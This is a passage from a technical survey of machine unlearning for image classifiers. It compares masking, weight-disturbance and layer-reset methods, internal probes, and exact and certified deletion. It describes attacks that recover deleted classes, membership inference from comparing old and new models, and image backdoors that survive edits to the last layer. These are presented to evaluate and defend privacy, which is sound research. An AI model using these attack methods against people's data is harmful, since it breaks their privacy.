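In a deep network, a developer doesn't know which features belong only to the forget set, so they have to guess which weights to change. An earlier method, SalUn, selects the weights with a large gradient on the forget set. Ding and colleagues' method, Retention-Based Masking, protects the weights with a large gradient on the retain set and trains the others. But the theory implies that ranking weights by their retain-set gradient fails in an exactly fitted model, where that gradient is zero for every weight. The ranking works only to the extent that the network's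 fit is imperfect.

Besides masking, SalUn and Retention-Based Masking both train the network on the images to be forgotten, with random wrong labels, while fine-tuning it on the retain set. Their results on ResNet-18 were as follows.

| Forget set and measure | Plain fine-tuning | SalUn | Retention-Based Masking | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random CIFAR-10 images: forget error | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
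| Random CIFAR-10 images: test accuracy | 94.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images: forget error | 0.1% | 27.8% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images: test accuracy | 75.5% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| One CIFAR-10 class: forget error | 8.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| One CIFAR-10 class: test accuracy | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |

Retention-Based Masking came much closer to the retrained model's error on the forget set than plain fine-tuning did. It took about two and a half minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 82 for retraining, but on CIFAR-100 it lost more than five percentage points of test accuracy. These comparisons don't show how much of the effect came from the mask and how much from the random labels, which directly raise the error on the forget set. CF-k and EU-k could use the mask without the labels, but Ding and colleagues' network results don't show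 whether that would help.

Random labels can also lower accuracy on images outside the forget set. Dolgova and Stich removed the digit nine from a classifier of handwritten digits and found that accuracy fell most on the digits whose features were closest to those of the nines. The fourth row of the linear example shows how this can happen. Training the forgotten input towards 0 pushes its prediction below the 1/2 that retraining would give, and also lowers the prediction for a similar new input.

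Fine-tuning on the retain set only partly repairs the damage. Dolgova and Stich prove that, after random-label unlearning in logistic regression, full fine-tuning can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained sample but still leave errors on new inputs that overlap with the forget set. To address this, they replace the random labels with predictions from a small network trained on the retained images nearest to the forgotten ones. These predictions are closer to what a retrained model would predict for the forgotten images.

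### Disturbing weights before fine-tuning

A developer can instead disturb some weights and then fine-tune the model to repair it. Zuo and colleagues propose two versions. Top-K picks the weights to which the network's output is most sensitive, while Random-k picks 5% of all weights at random. Both multiply the chosen weights by 1 + ε, where ε is small. These are their results for ResNet-18 after removing a random 5% of CIFAR-10.

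| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-5 | 86.5% | 99.2% | 587 s |
| EU-5 | 90.7% | 98.4% | 535 s |
| Top-K | 80.0% | 97.6% | 77 s |
| Random-k | 76.6% | 90.1% | 135 s |
| Retrained | 84.8% | 100% | 1,190 s |

Zuo and colleagues count lower accuracy on the forget set as better, so they rank their new methods, Top-K and Random-k, above CF-k and EU-k. But both new methods scored below the retrained model on that set, which is too low for a privacy request. CF-5 came closer to the retrained model's accuracy there and kept more accuracy on the retain set. Top-K is much faster than retraining, although its advantage shrank as the forget set grew. With 20% of the data removed, Top-K took 425 seconds and retraining took 1,401.

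The disturbance probably did not cause most of the forgetting. For ResNet-18, Zuo and colleagues set K to 45 and list this as 45 weights, out of about 11 million. K may instead count whole arrays of weights, in which case 45 would cover most of the network's 62 arrays. They also report that varying K between 0 and 50 made little difference. They did not compare Top-K with full fine-tuning without a disturbance, which would have shown how much the disturbance contributes.

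The fine-tuning objective makes the results harder to interpret. It includes a term that keeps the unlearned model's predictions on the forget set close to those of the original model, which Zuo and colleagues use in place of the retrained model. This term requires access to the forget set and, if anything, should reduce forgetting.

The linear example also suggests that a small disturbance helps little. If ε is 0.01, a forgotten weight of 1 becomes 1.01, and fine-tuning on the retained input leaves it there. In a deep network, the disturbance could still help by creating errors on retained images for fine-tuning to correct. A larger disturbance should create larger errors, but fine-tuning would then have to recover more accuracy.

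The two entries from a 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning contest in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark disturbed the network much more. Convolution-Transpose transposes the filters, which breaks the original fit across the network, so training on the retain set starts with large errors even if the original model had none. This may be why the method resisted the simple attack so well. Transposing only reorders the numbers in each filter, so any erasure has to come from the training that follows.

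Repeated-Noise-Injection resets the final layer, which completely discards its old values, and adds noise to the other layers. The noise hides the old values only in part, since a weight of 1 with random noise added is still 1 on average unless later training changes it.

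## What do the frozen layers keep?

The frozen layers keep the weights they had after training on the forget set. Tests of networks' internal layers show that such layers often hold enough information to recover what no longer appears in the outputs. CF-k and EU-k are based on the assumption that early layers compute general features, while the last layers hold what is specific to the training samples. Studies of catastrophic forgetting partly support this assumption, but the evidence on memorised samples is mixed, and some of it suggests that they are stored across the whole network.

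### The case for the last layers

Some of the evidence for the premise comes from continual learning. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained networks on the two tasks in sequence. They compared each layer's features before and after the second task using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. The early layers barely changed, while the last ones changed a great deal. Resetting the last layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the early layers restored less.

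These results show which layers change when a network forgets, but not which layers hold information about the old data. If training barely alters the early layers, any such information they held should survive. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear classifier to the internal features of networks that had forgotten the first task. A ResNet's accuracy on that task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the linear classifier brought it back to 75.9%. The same procedure on an untrained network reached only 42.0%. The classifier also relied more on the earlier layers after forgetting than before. This suggests that even full fine-tuning in response to a deletion request may leave the early layers mostly unchanged.

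*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) disputes the general claim about where forgetting happens. In some sequences of tasks, it finds that the earlier layers cause the loss of accuracy and the deeper ones do no harm, because they work equally well for any task. It attributes part of the disagreement to network size, since its result holds for networks with many more weights than the task needs.

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to a share of the training images, trained networks until they had memorised these labels, and measured how well each layer separated the images by label. In the early layers, mislabelled images still grouped with their true class. The random labels became separable abruptly in the last layers. When they reset only the final convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100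 to its weights from an earlier epoch, test accuracy rose to more than 90% of the best level the network had reached before it memorised the labels.

This result favours EU-k with a moderate k. If the memorised labels depend on the last convolutional layers, resetting those layers should remove the labels. EU-1 would not be enough, because the layer that mattered was below the three fully connected layers at the top of the network. Stephenson and colleagues left those three layers unchanged.

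### Evidence that memorised samples are spread out

Another experiment, closely resembling EU-k, gave the opposite result. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023) gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks to fit every label. They then reset a single layer to its initial weights, froze the others and trained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The layer had not trained on those labels since its reset, so the information must have come from the frozen layers.

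When the reset layer is the output layer, this procedure is EU-1. The result therefore agrees with EU-1's failure on the confusion test.

The experiment is conclusive only when the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the reset layer may have held them, or training may have found another solution that fits the correct labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with one layer reset gave over 70% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels at one stage of training, but under 10% by the end.

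Maini and colleagues also compared the gradients from the two groups of images. In every layer, the mislabelled 10% contributed about as much to the gradient in total as the other 90%. They then searched for the fewest neurons they had to switch off to change the prediction for one image, counting a whole channel as one neuron in convolutional layers. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over several layers.

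The two studies conflict most directly on what happens when a layer is reset to its earlier weights. In Maini and colleagues' networks, resetting the final layers had little effect on the memorised wrong labels, and the layers that did matter differed between network designs. The studies used different networks, and Stephenson and colleagues reported the recovery in test accuracy, whereas Maini and colleagues counted the wrong labels that survived. Resetting one layer also leaves it mismatched with the layers around it, so the network may stop producing the memorised labels even though the other layers still hold most of the information needed to produce them. Retraining the layer corrects the mismatch, which makes retraining the more relevant test for unlearning.

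Maini and colleagues' result covers only one layer at a time. Several layers may each be dispensable because the others carry the same information, but EU-k resets all of the last k layers together. The result therefore rules out EU-1 as a reliable way to erase wrong labels, but it doesn't show how well EU-10 or EU-50 would work.

Recent work has not settled this question. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of random noise, which it could only memorise. When only the components of the first layer's weights along about 45 of their most influential directions were kept, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. The same operation on the last layer could not separate the two kinds of data. In this case, the memorised data was easier to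 remove from the first layer than from the last, although noise images are far less like the rest of the data than a typical deleted photograph is.

Findings on generative models are also mixed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the Pythia language models learn memorised text largely in their lower layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites similar findings, but also a study that reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. For image generators, *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that very different internal activity can produce the same memorised image, and that memorisation is not confined to any type or depth of layer.

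### Why output scores cannot settle the question

A developer who wants to know what the frozen layers keep can't find out from the network's outputs alone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove this with a simple construction. Take any model g(x) = Wφ(x) + b that passes every output test, such as the retrained model. Let φ₀(x) stand for the original model's features. Now place both sets of features side by side in one hidden layer and connect the second set to the output with zero weights:

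g̃(x) = Wφ(x) + 0 · φ₀(x) + b = g(x).

The new model gives the same outputs as g for every input, so any score computed from outputs is also the same. This includes accuracy on the forget set, the success of a membership inference attack that queries the model, and the distance from the retrained model's predictions. But the hidden layer still contains everything the original model computed.

This model is contrived, but deleting the forgotten class's output unit, as in Golatkar and colleagues' baseline, has a similar effect. It reduces accuracy on the class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

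A more refined version can also pass tests that compare whole sets of predictions. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, froze all of a ResNet-18 except the output layer. In 6.2 seconds, they trained that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class removed. Of the six methods they compared, this one came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack and second closest on a measure of the difference between predictions, although none of the features had changed.

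The proof limits only what a good score can establish. A bad score is still informative, because a network that keeps predicting planted wrong labels has not forgotten them. Most of the evidence against CF-k in the later comparisons was of this kind, so the proof does not weaken it. The good scores for EU-k are harder to interpret.

### Tests that look inside a network

Researchers have several ways to examine the features themselves.

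- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on one layer's features while the network stays fixed. If it can pick out the forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others.
- A new output layer serves a similar purpose. The researcher replaces the old one with random weights, freezes everything below it and trains it on a few labelled images that include the forgotten class.
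- Mutual information measures how much a layer's features reveal about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class.
- Relearning time, which Hsu and colleagues measured for CF-k and EU-k, is the amount of further training a network needs before it performs well on the forget set again.

It matters whether the test uses labels from the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) includes a weaker attack that trains a new output layer on retained images alone and checks whether the class reappears. This training is essentially EU-1, so a network that has just undergone EU-1 should pass the test whatever its features contain.

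None of these tests should give zero after perfect unlearning. A network that has never trained on cats still learns to detect fur, ears and eyes from dogs and horses, and a probe can use those features to recognise cats. On CIFAR-10, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the forgotten class with 45.1% accuracy from a retrained ResNet-18. The same probe reached between 70% and 83% on four unlearned networks whose own accuracy on the class was at most 0.02%. Only the excess over 45.1%, about 25 to 38 percentage points, is evidence of incomplete forgetting.

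One retrained model is only a rough guide, because two training runs never give quite the same features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore retrain several models with different random seeds and check whether an unlearned model's probe scores fall within their range. A score above the range suggests the method has hidden the data. A score below it means the method erased more than retraining would, which someone could also detect.

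They applied this check to 14 methods of removing the digit three from a small classifier of handwritten digits. Almost every method cut accuracy on the threes to 0.6% or less, so the methods could not be ranked by their outputs. Deleting the output unit did not change any probe score. After gradient-based unlearning, a new output layer could relearn the digit better than on the retrained models. No approximate method fell within the range on every probe.

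With CF-k and EU-k, a probe on any frozen layer must score the same as it would on the original model, as long as the batch normalisation statistics also stay fixed. With k = 1, this applies to all the features the output layer receives. With a larger k, only the features above the frozen layers can change.

Probes can't prove that the data is gone. A linear probe may miss information that a more complex classifier could use, and a researcher who probes only some layers may skip the layer that holds it.

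### How much information CF-k and EU-k leave

Jeon and colleagues tested the internal features of networks unlearned with CF-k and EU-k. Their information difference index is based on the mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y), where Z_ℓ denotes the features at layer ℓ, and Y is 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others. The mutual information is zero if the features carry no information about Y and reaches its maximum if they determine Y completely. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer ℓ, reset the layers above and train them to tell the two groups apart. The retrained layers are a more powerful probe than a linear one.

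They add up the differences from the retrained model over the layers and divide by the same sum for the original model:

index = Σ [I_u(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_r(Z_ℓ; Y)] / Σ [I_o(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_r(Z_ℓ; Y)],

where u, r and o mark the unlearned, retrained and original models. An index of 1 matches the original model and 0 matches the retrained one. A negative index means that the features reveal less about the class than retraining would leave. In practice, they measured it at the ends of whole blocks of layers.

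The table shows their results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: index | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | ImageNet: index | ImageNet: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.671 | 95.1% | 0.102 | 76.2% |
| CF-5 | 0.675 | 95.5% | 0.701 | 74.2% |
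| CF-10 | −0.060 | 95.0% | 0.608 | 72.3% |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 95.3% | 0.183 | 71.2% |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | 93.6% | −0.051 | 65.8% |
| Retrained | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 75.9% |

Every method in the table misclassified at least 98% of the forgotten images on both datasets, so all of them would count as successful by accuracy alone. This includes CF-5, although Kurmanji and colleagues' version of CF-k had left a deleted class almost fully recognisable. By the index, the methods differ clearly. With k = 5, CF-k and EU-k both left more than half of the excess information on CIFAR-10. With k = 10, CF-k came close to the retrained model, while EU-k kept much less information than that model.

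On ImageNet, CF-k kept most of the information even with k = 10, while full fine-tuning removed about 90% of it. Freezing probably explains much of this difference, because ten layers are a smaller part of a ResNet-50 than of a ResNet-18. EU-10 removed nearly all of the information but lost ten percentage points of test accuracy. CF-5 scored 10.2 on a membership inference attack, close to the retrained model's 9.4, so the attack would not have revealed the problem with CF-5.

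An index can be near zero even when the blocks don't match the retrained model's, because differences in opposite directions cancel. If a frozen block holds 0.1 units more information than the same block of the retrained model, and a trained block holds 0.1 less, the index is zero. This could have happened with CF-10 on CIFAR-10, where the index is slightly negative. The frozen blocks hold exactly the same information as the original model's. If that is more than the same blocks hold in the retrained model, the trained blocks must hold less than their counterparts.

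Jeon and colleagues also tried the simpler test with a new output layer, trained on 2% of the CIFAR-10 data. The layer recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images when built on the retrained model's features, but more than 82% when built on the features left by SalUn and two other methods.

### Do unlearning methods mostly change the output layer?

Unlearning methods that can change every layer may still leave the early layers mostly unchanged, much as freezing does. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested methods for removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used CKA on three other image collections to compare the resulting models' features with those of the original and retrained models. After every method, the features were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

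Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each forgotten image to the most likely remaining class. It cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 1.0% and kept accuracy on new images of the retained classes at 76.9%, slightly above the retrained model's 75.6%. But on pictures of household and office objects, its features had a similarity of 91.6 out of 100 to the retrained model's, only slightly more than the original model's 89.8. Full fine-tuning lowered the similarity to 87.6 and still left the model recognising 9.9% of the forgotten images.

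To find out where unlearning methods change a network, Kim and colleagues ran them in two versions, one training all layers and the other only the last. The two versions had similar features and output scores. They conclude that current methods mainly modify the last layer, and suggest that this is the easiest way to satisfy a training objective based on outputs.

That explanation is plausible, but similarity to the original model is weak evidence that information remains. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so its features will tend to resemble the original's even if it has lost the information specific to the forgotten classes. The retrained model scores 100 only because Kim and colleagues compare it with itself. A second retrained model would score lower, so the original's 89.8 may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

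Kim and colleagues point out that removing random classes also makes the test too easy, because the 900 remaining classes include many similar ones. So they also removed classes chosen to resemble the images used for comparison. As they raised the number of these classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of the two best methods hardly changed, but their features matched the retrained model's less and less.

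### Relearning a class without any images

An attacker may be able to bring back a forgotten class with nothing but the unlearned network. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, do this as follows:

1. Draw random feature vectors from a normal distribution and pass them through the output layer.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it with the highest confidence, and give them that class as their label.
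3. Take the vectors with the lowest confidence, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the output layer on both groups, then test the network on real images.

They compared this with an earlier attack that uses five real images of the forgotten class to restore that class's row of output weights. The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class after each attack on a ResNet-18. Before the attacks, accuracy was below 9% in every case. The Bad Teacher method trains the network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set.

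| Method | CIFAR-10: no images | CIFAR-10: five images | Tiny-ImageNet: no images | Tiny-ImageNet: five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32.0% | 4.8% | 37.8% | 47.6% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 44.4% | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 70.9% | 44.2% | 86.2% |
| Retrained | 32.7% | 10.5% | 39.4% | 4.2% |

The last row again shows that accuracy after the attack should be compared with a retrained network's, not with zero. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could raise accuracy on the class from 0% to about a third in a network that had never trained on it. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same figure, so on average this attack revealed no trace of the class beyond what retraining leaves. Bad Teacher left the class almost fully recoverable.

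Averages can hide differences between classes. Dehghani and colleagues therefore also compute a score for each class,

score = 2AB / (A + B),

where A is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the retained classes and B is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten one. They then subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. For full fine-tuning, the largest excess was 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100, so some classes were easier to recover than after retraining.

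On Tiny-ImageNet, the five-image attack recovered 47.6% of the class after full fine-tuning, compared with 4.2% after retraining. So a method can match retraining under one attack and fail badly under another. Dehghani and colleagues did not test CF-k or EU-k, but CF-1 would probably do worse than full fine-tuning, because its output layer receives exactly the features that the original model used to recognise the class.

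### A backdoor below the edited layer

Information in unchanged layers can have practical consequences, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they tried to remove backdoors from a ResNet-18. They had trained it on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned by one of three triggers (a small patch, a blended noise pattern or a slight warp). The defender knew about only 10% of the poisoned images. The attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time after retraining on all the other images, including the remaining poisoned ones, and full fine-tuning did no better.

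They then edited either the last layer or a middle one, whichever did better on validation images. The edit removed the directions in which the features of the known poisoned images differed most from those of clean images. The defence looks excellent on two measures. It lowered the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, and it reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

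The triggers were still present inside the network after its last layer was edited. A test of the features just below that layer gave 94%, 100% and 73% for the three triggers, compared with 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% for a network that had never trained on poisoned images. The test is much less informative for the second trigger, a blended pattern, because it can be detected even from a clean network's features.

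One training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images then raised the attack's success rate to 97%, 100% and 76%. In a clean network, the rate was 1% to 2% after the same step. After an edit to the middle layer, the backdoor took five steps to return.

Like CF-k and EU-k, this edit leaves the layers below it unchanged. Because the backdoor returns quickly, if a developer edits the last layer and then fine-tunes on a retain set that still contains most of the poisoned images, the fine-tuning would probably restore the backdoor.

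### From whole classes to single photographs

Most of these internal tests, including the index, the comparison of features and the relearning attacks, measure whether a network can still tell the forgotten class from the others. They are of little use for checking whether one person's photograph has been forgotten. A network's features will separate cats from dogs whether or not a particular cat photo was in the training data, so a class probe would give nearly the same score before and after a perfect deletion.

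Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and evaluate only the removal of classes, because removing one image is unlikely to measurably shift the features as a whole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a related problem when they removed a random 10% of the data. A random sample shares no features that distinguish it from the rest, so their edit had nothing specific to the sample to remove. On a ResNet-18, removing directions computed from a random set of retained images changed the network's behaviour on the forgotten images almost as much as removing directions computed from the forgotten images themselves.

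The evidence on individual samples comes mainly from wrong labels that networks have memorised, as in Stephenson and colleagues' and Maini and colleagues' experiments and in the confusion test. Wrong labels are useful because a network can't learn them from other images. Ordinary deletion requests involve correct labels, and the closest match is another of Maini and colleagues' experiments. They selected atypical images, which a network is likely to misclassify unless it trains on them, and retrained single layers on typical images alone. The network still classified the atypical images with 100% accuracy whichever layer they retrained, so the frozen layers had apparently kept what it needed to recognise them.

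Maini and colleagues also tried to control where a network stores such samples. During training, they reserved some neurons in every layer for general use and switched on a few of the others only for particular images. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. On CIFAR-10, the share of mislabelled images that still received their wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network misclassified unusual or ambiguous ones. Since they switched off all these neurons at once, the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could remove one person's image and keep the rest.

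## Can changing only the last layers ever remove the data completely?

Changing only the last layers removes the data completely if the forget set had no influence on the frozen layers, for instance because a developer pretrained them on other data. EU-k then gives the same result as full retraining. If the whole network was trained on the forget set, EU-k can't be exact, but a developer who adds noise during training or unlearning can sometimes prove that little of the data remains.

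### The condition for exact deletion

Suppose a company downloads a network that another organisation trained on public images. It freezes all but the last k layers and trains those on its customers' photographs. If a customer asks for deletion, full retraining would start from the same downloaded network and train new last layers on the remaining photographs. EU-k follows the same steps, so its result has the same distribution, and the "exact" in its name is accurate for the whole model. CF-k isn't exact even in this case, because it doesn't reset the last layers.

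According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a guarantee covers a given weight only if each of its inputs either never depended on the training data or can itself be corrected after a deletion.

A small example shows why the frozen layers matter. Suppose the frozen part of a model only subtracts the average of the training inputs, which are 1, 3 and 8, so it stores the number 4. A developer deletes the 8 and retrains everything above the frozen part on 1 and 3. Anyone who knows the two retained inputs can still recover the deleted one from the stored average:

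3 × 4 − (1 + 3) = 8.

Full retraining would have lowered the average to 2. The frozen layers of a deep network depend on the forget set in more complicated ways, which makes the data harder to recover but doesn't remove the dependence.

Pretraining alone isn't enough if the company fine-tunes the whole downloaded network on its customers' photographs, because every layer then depends on them. If the company kept the original download, it can still restore the frozen layers to their pretrained weights and train new last layers on the retain set. This meets the standard of Goel and colleagues, who accept any procedure whose result is indistinguishable from a model trained only on the retain set. But the company loses whatever accuracy it gained by fine-tuning the earlier layers.

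Smaller dependencies on the deleted data can also break the guarantee. The deleted photograph may have been among the public images used for pretraining, or the batch normalisation averages may include it. In their first runs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues multiplied all features by a constant computed from 2,000 training images, any of which someone might ask to delete. They later computed the constant from random noise images instead.

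### Subtracting a sample from a ridge regression

The simplest exact case is an output layer fitted by ridge regression on fixed features. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Let φ be the feature vector of an image, and let y be its label, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weights depend on the training data only through two sums:

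G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. G describes how the features occur together, and B describes how they occur with each class. To delete the samples in a forget set F, a developer subtracts their terms from both sums and solves again:

W′ = (G − Σ_F φφᵀ + λI)⁻¹(B − Σ_F φyᵀ).

Retraining on the retain set would produce the same two sums and therefore the same weights, which don't depend on a random starting point or the number of epochs.

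Suppose a model with one output trains on three samples with λ = 1. Their features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their targets are 1, 0 and 1. The developer then deletes the third sample, which contributed 1 to every entry of G and (1, 1) to B.

| Quantity | All three samples | After deleting the third |
|---|---|---|
| G, row by row | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
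| G + λI, row by row | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| Weights | (0.625, 0.125) | (0.5, 0) |

Unlike CF-k and EU-k, this method needs the deleted samples instead of the retained ones, along with the stored sums.

It is also fast. On 45,000 images with features from DINOv2, a public image model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that solving again was 52 to 70 times as fast as retraining the output layer, and that storing the inverse matrix and updating it directly was 158 to 193 times as fast as retraining. Solving again takes about d³/3 operations for d features, however few samples the developer deletes. For a small request, it is therefore at most roughly 3N/d times as fast as retraining on N samples, or about 88 times with 45,000 images and 1,537 features.

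### Exact deletion in a longer pipeline

Developers usually use the data to make other choices too, and a deletion can change those choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a pipeline that chooses λ by its score on validation images, then uses the fitted model to label 44,000 unlabelled images and also trains on those labels. Deleting one labelled image changed the best λ in 6% of cases with DINOv2 features and in 20% with weaker features. In those cases, a developer who subtracted the sample but kept the old λ would have got a different model from the one that retraining would produce.

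Their method first calculates the most a deletion could change any score, then rechecks only the choices where the winner's lead is small enough to disappear. In all 2,400 requests, on three image datasets, the result matched a complete rerun up to rounding error. But rechecking reduces the time saved. With 100 or 200 classes, many leads are small, and deleting a labelled image was only about three times as fast as a rerun.

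Accuracy depends on where the features come from. With DINOv2 features and 1,000 labelled images, the model reached about 98% on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images. Photographs used to train DINOv2 can't be removed this way. To extend the guarantee to every weight, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used 544 edge and colour filters designed by hand, without training images. Accuracy with these filters was about 49%, or 66% with the output layer fitted to all 45,000 labelled images. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper reached 92.7%.

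### Comparing the model before and after

Exact deletion doesn't hide who asked for it. Someone who has both the old and the new model can compare them, and the difference depends directly on the deleted samples:

W′ − W = (G′ + λI)⁻¹ Σ_F φ(φᵀW − yᵀ),

where G′ is the sum after deletion. In the small example, both weights fall by 0.125, so the change points in the same direction as the deleted features, (1, 1). In general the matrix in front distorts the direction, but an attacker with a list of candidate records can still check which of them fit the change.

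Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 256 output layers, which they deliberately let overfit so that there was something to leak. They measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it scores a deleted record higher than one that was never in that model's training data (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The U-LiRA attack did no better than chance when given only the new model. An attack given both the old and new models reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98 for batches of 250 deletions, depending on the data and features, and 0.9998 for a single deletion in one setting.

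Full retraining has the same weakness because it produces the same new model. Publishing predicted labels without scores brought the AUC for single deletions close to chance on CIFAR-10 (0.50 to 0.51) and to 0.54 on CIFAR-100. Even there, the attack identified 8.1% of the deleted records while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Reliably hiding a deletion request would require noise designed for that purpose, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test.

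### Certified removal

Most output layers use a different loss, for which no formula gives the new weights directly. A developer can calculate an approximate correction, but weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal a sample. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that only one training sample has. With weight decay, retraining without that sample gives the feature a weight of exactly zero, so any nonzero weight, however small, shows that the sample was in the training data.

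They therefore require the two distributions of models to overlap almost completely. Let M be the removal method, A the training algorithm, D the training data and x the deleted sample. Certified removal requires that, for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, any outcome can be at most about 11% more likely under one distribution than under the other. If ε is 1, it can be at most about 2.7 times as likely. A looser version adds a small probability δ, such as one in ten thousand, to this limit.

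For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, their method works as follows:

1. Before training, draw a random vector b and add b · w to the loss, which shifts the final weights w by an unknown amount.
2. When a request arrives, apply one Newton step, a correction calculated from the slope and curvature of the loss.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the remaining error and add it to a running total.
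4. If the total exceeds what the noise can hide, retrain from scratch with new noise.

Adding more noise allows more deletions before the model must be retrained, but it lowers accuracy even before anything is deleted. Guo and colleagues classified photographs of scenes using features from a network trained on other images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% when they added enough noise and regularisation to support over 10,000 deletions at ε = 1. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

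Bhattacharjee and colleagues later ran this method through 1,000 deletions. It reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for exact deletion with ridge regression, and was only 6.4 times as fast as retraining. The guarantee of ε = 1 applied separately to each of ten classifiers, one per class, so the simple bound for all ten together is ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Where ridge regression is accurate enough, it gives a stronger guarantee with less computation.

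### When no clean features are available

A developer without suitable public data may have to train the lower layers on private data as well. Guo and colleagues suggest training them with differential privacy, which limits each sample's effect and adds noise during training, so that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of models. The frozen layers then still depend on the forget set, but only within a known limit. If the lower layers satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ and the output layer allows certified removal with ε₂, the whole model allows certified removal with ε₁ + ε₂.

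On photographs of house numbers, this reached 71.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% for training the whole network with differential privacy. The guarantee covered only ten deletions. Each additional record uses up more of the privacy budget, so covering more at the same ε would require more noise in the lower layers.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, instead divide the data in advance. Core data, such as a public image collection, will never need deleting, while user data might. They train an ordinary network f on the core data, then fix its weights and add a second set, u, for the user data:

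output = f(x) + ∇f(x) · u.

Here ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for image x is to each network weight, and u holds one adjustment per weight. User data can therefore adjust every layer's response without changing the core weights. Setting u to zero removes all user data exactly.

With a squared loss and a penalty on u, fitting the adjustments is a ridge regression on the sensitivities. But a ResNet-50 has millions of weights, so the matrix G is too large to store or invert. To delete only some of the user data, Golatkar and colleagues approximate the correction by gradient descent, then add noise to hide the remaining error. They prove an upper bound on how much information about the deleted samples remains in the weights. More noise lowers this bound but raises the test error.

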